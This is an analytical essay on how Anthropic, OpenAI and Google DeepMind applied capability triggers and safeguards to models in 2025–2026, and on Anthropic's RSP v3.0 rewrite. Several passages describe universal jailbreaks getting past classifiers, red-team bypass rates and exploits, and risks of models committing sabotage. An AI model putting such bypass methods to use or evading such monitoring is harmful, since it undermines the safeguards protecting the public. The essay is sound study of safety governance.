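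Once one model reaches the trigger, its successors usually will too, since developers rarely build a new flagship that is less capable in biology. Every new model then meets the trigger, so whether a release is acceptable depends on the safeguards, which also have to improve as the models do. Suppose, as in the invented example, that 100 groups a year attempt an attack and the developer tolerates 0.02 extra successful attacks a year.

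| Rise in each group's chance of success | Extra attacks a year without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.01 | None |
| 0.2 percentage points | 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.4 percentage points | 0.4 | 95% |
| 1 percentage point | 1 | 98% |

A trigger set at 0.1 points would separate the weakest of these models from the other three but would not distinguish among those three. The developer could add higher triggers, as Anthropic did with its higher safety levels and OpenAI with Critical. But someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for models that fall between two triggers.

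### Claude Opus 4 and a capability Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic faced this decision first. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which it had never applied to a model before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to give the next one stronger protections even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary.

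A model reaches the trigger if it could significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic measured this help against the tools available in 2023 and focused on biological weapons.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic distinguished rule-outs from rule-in tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed the trigger. Rule-in tests are much harder to run and typically involve human participants. Anthropic mostly ran rule-outs, so a high score could leave open whether the model had crossed the trigger.

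In the test closest to a real attack, participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, an uplift that Anthropic reported as 2.53 times. The uplift was 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4. All participants made errors that Anthropic classed as critical failures.

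Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule the capability out. That caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. The same score of 63 percent would have been an uplift of 3.15 times if the internet group had averaged 20 percent, or 2.1 times if it had averaged 30 percent.

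The trial could not have shown that Opus 4 had reached the upper line, because even perfect plans give an uplift of only 4 times when the control group scores 25 percent. Writing a plan also falls far short of making a weapon. Anthropic called such trials much weaker proxies for real attacks, and said it had used similar lines for them to be conservative.

Anthropic had based its thresholds on how much uplift would be acceptable, roughly as the risk-management critics had asked. But it gave the resulting multiples without stating the underlying level of risk.

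The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks that the model completes itself | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
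| DNA designs meant to evade screening by suppliers | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory work | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Specialists from Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They found that it substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, though it still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

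Anthropic had no formula for combining these results. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the two virology tasks. Both scores fell between the two lines, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. The company considered the rest of the evidence and released Sonnet 4 with the older protections.

For Opus 4, Anthropic described ASL-3 as a precaution that it might later remove. But by its own account, its policy required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the trigger, including Opus 4.

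### How Anthropic decided its safeguards were good enough

Activating ASL-3 settled which standard applied, but Anthropic still had to show that its safeguards met it. The policy required the safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that this phrase had several reasonable readings. It rejected strict readings that would require protection against every path to harm, or safeguards that never fail, partly because they would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits.

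The company also thought it was impossible to confidently quantify the risk. It settled on a qualitative test, which was to identify the most likely paths by which a model could help someone get a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles along them.

This was a risk judgment made under a framework built on capability triggers. Anthropic had to decide which threats were likely enough to matter and how much protection was enough, and it could do so without changing the framework.

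Anthropic expected an amateur to need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. The amateur would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past the safeguards on a whole subject. Anthropic's main defence was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor requests and answers and block dangerous ones in real time.

Much of the evidence for this defence came from a public challenge, in which people tried to get an earlier version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours on average. The answers they got usually contained less detail than an unprotected model would have given.

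Anthropic warned that the classifiers in the released product might be easier to beat because they were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests. In automated tests, the version it planned to release blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 prompts that combined harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. It also blocked 98.3 percent of a set of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report flaws. A previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks blocked 93.1 percent of the same set.

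These figures can't directly replace the share of attempts stopped in the earlier calculation, because they count individual prompts and an attacker can try many. If each prompt had an independent 1.7 percent chance of getting through, somebody who tried 100 of them would have an 82 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A single answer would be of little use to the amateur Anthropic had in mind, so the risk depended heavily on how hard universal jailbreaks were to find and how quickly the company could respond to them.

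Anthropic came closest to estimating the remaining risk when it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It planned to learn of new jailbreaks through the bug bounty, outside intelligence firms and a slower but more powerful monitoring system, and then retrain the classifiers. In one experiment, retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

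One day in ten still gives a patient attacker plenty of time, since they could save up questions and wait. Anthropic replied that most jailbreaks also make the model less useful, and it tested this with one that an expert had developed. It divided 24 novices into three groups of eight and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. The group with a protected model and a working jailbreak did no better than the group with only internet search, even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems. The group with an unprotected model did significantly better than both. The groups were small, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might degrade the model's answers less.

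The company accepted weaker protection against attackers who needed only a little help, or who were pursuing a kind of weapon it had not focused on. It considered these threats less likely but admitted it was uncertain.

### ChatGPT agent and the High threshold in biology

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company decided to treat the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

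OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and each new one was only a little better. OpenAI thought these improvements could together cross the threshold, even if each one alone might never have looked big enough to do so.

ChatGPT agent's test results were modest. It did better than OpenAI's earlier models on questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but worse than the median PhD scientist, who scored 42 percent. On practical virology questions, every model OpenAI tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40 percent, so that result was little evidence of what had changed.

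SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found a clearer improvement when it gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard questions that depend on a thorough search of the scientific literature. The model answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced attacker by months. These findings support general caution better than they support applying the High threshold, which concerns novices.

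OpenAI reached its decision without a trial like Anthropic's, in which some people had the model and others didn't. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with such a trial.

OpenAI's internal panel then had to decide whether the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk, under the rule the company had adopted three months earlier. Staff had worked out which steps an attacker would have to complete and where AI would help most. They trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a fast classifier to flag any conversation about biology. A second, slower model checked whether each answer in those conversations was safe to show. OpenAI also planned to ban users who sought help with biological weapons and, in extreme cases, to notify the police.

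In tests, the model responded safely to 87.9 percent of the difficult prompts that specialists had used to try to defeat its training. The classifier recognized 96 percent of biology-related content, and the second model caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set. If these layers failed independently, about 2.4 percent of the specialists' prompts would succeed (0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838)). But OpenAI measured the layers on different sets of prompts, and a good jailbreak may defeat several layers at once, so the true figure could be quite different.

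VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. According to the same article, testing revealed seven universal exploits, and OpenAI's engineers used the findings to write fixes before the launch.

The panel relied on an internal Safeguards Report to conclude that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, leaving out details that might help attackers, so outsiders had to take part of the decision on trust. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* objected that OpenAI hadn't said whether its High security controls were in place, and that outsiders couldn't easily have disproved a claim that they were.

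### Gemini 2.5 and Google DeepMind's early warnings

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" to flag a model that may be approaching one of its Critical Capability Levels.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to pass the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version designed for longer reasoning, passed it too. Working on its own, Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy hacking challenges and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of 13 hard ones. Google DeepMind concluded that neither model had reached the cyber level itself, but it added safeguards and tested more often.

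Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reported that Deep Think had also passed the early warning for CBRN weapons. The evidence included multiple-choice questions on knowledge that an attacker would need but that isn't enough to cause severe harm. Specialists also graded longer answers about different stages of an attack and carried out red-teaming. They found that the model gave an attacker uplift at some stages of some routes to harm. Google DeepMind said it needed further study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the trigger itself.

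Google DeepMind added safeguards without waiting for that study. It blocked dangerous answers, monitored use, limited or disabled abusive accounts, and tested the safeguards against jailbreaks. Its security already met the level it recommended for a model that had reached the trigger. It then concluded from an internal safety case that these measures addressed the risks it had identified. Version 2.0 of the framework required a safety case for a model that had reached the trigger, so the company was applying that rule to a model that had only set off the alarm.

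Google DeepMind also pointed out that an attack of this kind is difficult to carry out because it takes specialized skills and restricted materials. Seven weeks later, the company redefined its CBRN trigger in terms of additional expected harm. The EU code doesn't explain this change, but the findings about Deep Think might. A company that has just found that its model knows a great deal, but is unsure how much harm could follow, has a reason to define the trigger by harm. This explanation is a conjecture based only on the dates and the similar reasoning.

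| Model | Status of the trigger | Main evidence on capability | Main evidence on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biology: not ruled out | Uplift of 2.53 times in written plans; mixed results elsewhere | Attacks on earlier classifiers, automated tests, a trial with a jailbreak |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology: treated as reached, without definitive evidence | Small gains over models already near the threshold; expert opinion | Tests of refusal training and classifiers, red-teaming |
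| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Biology: early warning passed, trigger undecided | Question sets and expert red-teaming | An internal safety case |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think | Cyber: early warning passed, trigger not reached | Hacking challenges | Added safeguards and more frequent testing |

### From test scores to the laboratory

These companies were estimating what people could do in a laboratory from tests of a model's knowledge or of what people could write with its help. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, within weeks of Opus 4's release. Anthropic had also acknowledged that it wasn't sure how uplift on its tests translated into real-world uplift, and the experts it surveyed disagreed about how much a lack of hands-on skill would hold people back.

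*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) provided some evidence from laboratory work. The few earlier studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer, or covered only a short period. Researchers randomly assigned novices to work with or without AI models on tasks using techniques that have legitimate purposes but could also be misused. They registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Of the novices with access to the models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

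The models did not measurably help with finishing the work, although leading models already outperformed experts on written tests. In Anthropic's planning trial, by contrast, access to Opus 4 had raised the average score from 25 to 63 percent. The trials used different tasks and scoring, but a developer that relied only on written plans could easily have overestimated how much a model would help someone in the lab.

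So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real benefit, so its result doesn't show that the extra safeguards were a mistake. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released more capable ones since.

The result came too late to influence the 2025 frameworks, but it affects how to describe this cause. Developers could no longer rule out that their models would enable amateurs to make weapons, though they had not shown that the models would. Anthropic later explained its decision on Opus 4 in those terms.

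### The record since 2025

Developers continued to treat later models as having reached these triggers. Citing its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic first listed the tests meant to rule out ASL-4, then the ASL-3 tests as additional. ASL-4 concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A later Anthropic system card includes a virology uplift trial for ASL-4 and red-teaming with CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models.

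By 2026, Anthropic's models had improved further on some of the same tests. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4 percent on the virology questions with images. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 48.3 percent and human experts 22.1 percent. In an uplift trial, average scores ranged from 27 percent for the control group to 68 percent for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. The ratio between these scores is almost the same as in the 2025 trial of Opus 4, though the trials may not be comparable. The average number of critical failures was more informative. It fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview.

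Like Opus 4 a year earlier, Mythos Preview could design DNA that would assemble correctly or DNA that would evade screening, but it still couldn't reliably design DNA that did both.

Google DeepMind still defined its triggers by inherent risk in its Gemini 3 Pro report, written after the September 2025 rewrite. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity without reaching the trigger, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done the same. The alert was useful when the first model set it off, but it can't distinguish between models that all set it off. OpenAI has gone further, naming Astra its first model at Critical in cybersecurity.

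### Whether these models caused the new wording

OpenAI's explanation is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, because it appears in the rewritten framework itself. The dates also fit, since OpenAI made its prediction in April and treated a model as High in July. The nature of the change fits too, because the repeated capability tests of 2023 could have shown that ChatGPT agent refused dangerous requests, but not that OpenAI would ban the people who made them.

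OpenAI's stated reason, growing capability, may not be its main one, and it is more flattering than a wish for discretion. It would explain why a company needs some way to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, but not why the new rule leaves out a limit on the remaining risk.

Only some of Google DeepMind's changes came after its models set off early warnings. It made safety-case reviews standard in February 2025, before Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold, so it may have been preparing for such a model but can't have been responding to one. The acceptance criteria and the triggers based on expected harm came after both early warnings. The phrases that the acceptance criteria share with the EU code are stronger evidence of why Google DeepMind adopted those criteria than the order of events is.

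Reaching a trigger was neither sufficient nor necessary for a developer to change its framework. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 but kept its capability triggers for another nine months, until it replaced some of them with risk reports. Meta and xAI were already writing in terms of risk in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

The wording of the older policies may explain some of this difference in timing. Anthropic could interpret "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" as a test of the remaining risk, so it could make the judgment without rewriting its policy. OpenAI had less room for interpretation because its 2023 framework allowed a release only if the model scored "medium" or below after safeguards.

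## Anthropic's 2026 replacement of triggers with risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic faced the same laws, critics and increasingly capable models as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but made only two small changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new policy still lists capability triggers, but Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever it lacks the safeguards a trigger requires. Instead, it promises to publish regular reports on how much risk its models pose.

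### The policy before 2026

Anthropic had trouble with its fixed tests from the start. Its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised in 2023. Even if it had, its methods couldn't have predicted the margin with confidence.

In version 2.0, published that month, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and stopped specifying tests in advance. Instead, it would make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each trigger. If staff couldn't make that case, the model needed the next set of safeguards, which is why Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had taken time that teams could have spent improving their methods.

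Anthropic's two revisions in 2025 did not change this rule. Version 2.1, on 31 March, added a trigger called CBRN-4 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split the trigger for AI research into two levels. Version 2.2, on 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that amateurs were more likely to get around safeguards with a jailbreak than with stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. The change made ASL-3 easier to meet in the month Anthropic first applied it.

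*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, quotes the old policy's central promise that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". So the old policy already referred to acceptable risk, although in practice Anthropic used capability triggers and lists of safeguards to decide what was acceptable.

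In 2023, the promise had an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's triggers without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

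In version 3.0, Anthropic separates the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs from those it will put in place whatever its competitors do.

| Trigger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, for people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
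| Significant help with novel weapons, for example to teams of experts with moderate resources | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state hackers |
| AI systems in a position to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, how the company monitors them, and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems won't commit such sabotage |
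| AI that could fit two years of AI progress into one | Research on security, full logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic's plan for the first trigger nearly matches its own recommendation, which it expects to meet. The two differ much more for the last trigger, where the recommendation includes controls that even the company's chief executive couldn't get around, while Anthropic's plan consists mostly of research projects and monitoring. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of such advanced AI.

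The recommendations also describe safeguards by what a developer should be able to argue, instead of listing specific controls for future models as the old AI Safety Levels did. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid." It still uses the old levels as names for protections already in place.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could fit two years of progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it may rarely have enough information to know whether either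 situation applies.

### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic now has to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its progress on them. By April 2026 it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

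The Risk Reports come closest to the risk judgments that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on all its public models and on any internal model that could pose significant additional risk. For each threat, staff describe what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. They then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

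Version 3.0 has no limit on the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose Anthropic estimated that a model with safeguards would lead to 0.04 extra successful attacks a year, twice the hypothetical tolerance of 0.02 in the first section. A company with that tolerance would have to improve its safeguards before release. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could release the model if it published its assessment and explained why the benefits were worth the risk.

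It could also argue that a competitor's model already offered attackers the same help, so most of the 0.04 would happen anyway. Anthropic set extra conditions for using this marginal-risk argument when the absolute risk across the industry is high. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors', describe any benefits of continuing, and explain what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

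Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model capable of the doubling in progress described above and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their opinion of its reasoning. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic said it would try to arrange reviews before they were required.

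Anthropic revised the new policy three times by the end of May 2026. In version 3.1, it specified that its research trigger meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 strengthened outside review by letting the Trust request reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised the trigger for novel weapons to match the threat more closely.

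### Triggers that staff could neither confirm nor rule out

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low or that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It called this a "zone of ambiguity".

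Anthropic could still add safeguards under this kind of uncertainty, as it had done with Opus 4. But the uncertainty undermined another purpose of the triggers. Anthropic had hoped that reaching one would produce evidence that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Being unable to rule out a risk is a good enough reason for a company to take precautions, but a weak argument for requiring everyone else to take them.

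Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie paper on if-then commitments. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single line could come early enough for a company to cross it without imposing serious risk, but late enough for the danger to be convincing.

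Anthropic had a similar problem with AI research. Under version 2.1, a model reached the lower of the two research triggers, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A whole job is difficult to test. A model might do well on every short programming task and still be unable to choose a sensible experiment, notice that the results look wrong and keep a project going for weeks. Once a model can do the short tasks, the company has to rely more on people's opinions of what the model could do.

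On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 trigger. But it added that ruling the trigger out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" and was becoming harder, as it had already noted in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it decided not to depend on its rule-outs alone and promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the first, for Opus 4.6, with the February announcement. Anthropic was therefore already writing about the risk without first settling whether the model had reached the trigger.

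Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and the duty to write the affirmative case. The only remaining research trigger is the doubling of progress, which had previously defined the higher level, AI R&D-5. A sceptic could reasonably point out that Anthropic removed a trigger just as it became difficult to show that its models were below it. But the new policy requires Risk Reports to cover sabotage, so Anthropic kept much of the analysis and dropped the requirement to show that it had reduced the risk enough.

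The new trigger doesn't look easier to measure. Staff would have to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without the model, and nobody can observe that directly.

### A reason not to declare a trigger

Uncertainty matters more when acting on one of the possible answers would be very expensive. Karnofsky describes this problem with CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, capability thresholds that Anthropic's leadership thought its models had a reasonable probability of reaching within two years.

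Staff generally understood that a model at either level would need security against state-backed hackers, and perhaps safeguards that those hackers couldn't jailbreak. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. Declaring that a model had reached one of these triggers could therefore do the company enormous damage, and he expected little public benefit from it.

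Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want its staff to assess risk under that pressure.

Suppose staff thought it equally likely that a model had or hadn't reached CBRN-4. Under the old policy, they would have had to treat it as if it had, because they couldn't show that it was far enough below the trigger. That would have stopped the company's main business. Each judgment during testing, such as how to grade an ambiguous answer or whether to run another trial, would have given them a chance to avoid that result. Under version 3.0, they can report that they are unsure, and a pause no longer follows automatically.

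Only Karnofsky's account gives pressure on the people assessing the models as a reason. The policy and the company's announcement both explain that the higher requirements were too hard for the company to meet alone. His account is credible partly because it is unflattering to his employer, but it is one person's recollection, and he was arguing for a change he had spent a year promoting.

Karnofsky believes the ASL-3 requirements made Anthropic much better at resisting jailbreaks because they set an ambitious but achievable goal. Teams with other priorities had to cooperate, since the whole company knew about the goal. But the goals for the next level seemed so remote that staff could only gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope for more time. He compares this with a runner, who will finish faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record. Anthropic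 designed the roadmap to set ambitious but achievable goals.

### A pause by one company

In the policy itself, Anthropic most prominently cites what it calls a collective action problem. If it stopped to build safeguards while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

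Anthropic knew in 2023 that it probably couldn't meet the highest requirements alone, and it hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time those requirements applied. By 2026 it thought that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

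Karnofsky disagrees with the usual description of AI companies as reluctant competitors who would all slow down if they could trust each other. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. A pause could still persuade governments that the danger was real, but he expects it would look like a false alarm if the evidence were ambiguous. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

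Anthropic listed the political climate as one cause of the rewrite, while Karnofsky wrote that weak prospects for regulation were not new and that the rewrite was mainly about fixing design flaws. He thinks both accounts are honest, and that people who understood the original policy differently now disagree about what changed.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many readers objected to the rewrite in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like ropes tying a sailor to a mast. The employees had presented it as a firm commitment, unlike the vaguer assurances about not advancing AI capabilities. Another argued that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the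 if-then structure.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the old policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the company might later change it was a separate question. His critic compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then uses a clause allowing it to change its privacy policy and shares them all. The comparison is fair from the standpoint of readers who had asked what Anthropic would actually do, but less fair as a description of the written policy, which had contained an exception for competitors since 2023.

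Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment. He says he never expected companies to pause alone. In 2023, METR suggested that policies allow a company to continue if others were racing ahead, provided it openly declared its own work no longer safe. His Carnegie paper included a similar exception. In the comments, Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what or who had relied on it, though he suspected there was some truth to the complaints.

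His reply is a better answer to the charge that he changed his own position than to the charge against Anthropic. If Anthropic intended its promise to be conditional, it could have put the condition in the headline and corrected people who described the promise as absolute.

### Whether the pressure has moved to the risk estimate

One commenter took Karnofsky's account of the pressure to understate models' abilities as evidence that Anthropic couldn't govern itself. If staff felt that pressure, the commenter argued, the conflict between safety and commercial success was real and would grow. Removing the penalty for an honest answer doesn't remove that conflict, and it leaves the company free to release a dangerous model.

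Karnofsky replied that this kind of pressure doesn't imply a failure of governance. He was describing the pressure people often feel not to admit a mistake, rather than orders from executives. He also rejected the assumption that a stricter commitment is always less reckless, since he doesn't think pausing is clearly the best way to reduce risk.

A report that doesn't automatically stop the business should be easier to write honestly, but only because its conclusion matters less. Anthropic still has reasons to prefer a low estimate. Finding high risk would bring bad publicity and might attract regulators. If Anthropic concluded that it had a significant lead, it might have to delay, and if it concluded that a model could double the pace of progress, it might have to accept outside review. These consequences are much less severe than a pause of several years, but each still depends on a judgment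 the company makes about itself.

The new name may not help much either. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, discussed the worry that a safety case encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe, and doubted that calling the document a risk report would make researchers write more about extreme dangers.

The commenter who questioned Anthropic's ability to govern itself also argued that a company has more reason for caution if nobody can tell how dangerous a model is, but that Anthropic had responded by removing its firm limits. The commenter quoted the first version of the policy, in which Anthropic wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic's reasoning had changed considerably by version 3.0, which said that what matters to society "is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".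 Karnofsky's answer again depends on his view that a pause by one company would achieve little, so anyone who rejects that view has little reason to accept the rest of his answer.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A release that broke the old promise would have caused a scandal, while a report that admits high risk and defends the release probably won't. They were less worried than other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the exception had always made the promise conditional.

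They compare three choices Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and fall behind when it couldn't meet the requirements. It could keep the promise and use the exception at that point, which would give it an incentive to claim that its additional risk was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last. The comparison is persuasive if Anthropic couldn't meet the higher requirements, though the second choice would at least have forced the company to announce that it was using the exception. Karnofsky had considered this too, and expected that such an announcement wouldn't alarm anyone.

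Williams and Freund found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place. It did weaken its plans for future safeguards, particularly security against state hackers, which it now only recommends. Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards that it could relax if competitors did less, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation.

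Williams and Freund welcomed the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of internal models, and said no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. Williams and Freund thought it could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed very capable models. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

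### What Anthropic's reasons can explain about 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks before these explanations were published, but some of the problems were already known. Anthropic had described its difficulties with fixed tests and safety margins in October 2024. OpenAI certainly knew that version of the policy, because it cited Anthropic's reports as a parallel to its own. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, two months before version 2 of OpenAI's framework, so people inside at least one leading company already thought the old kind of rule needed replacing.

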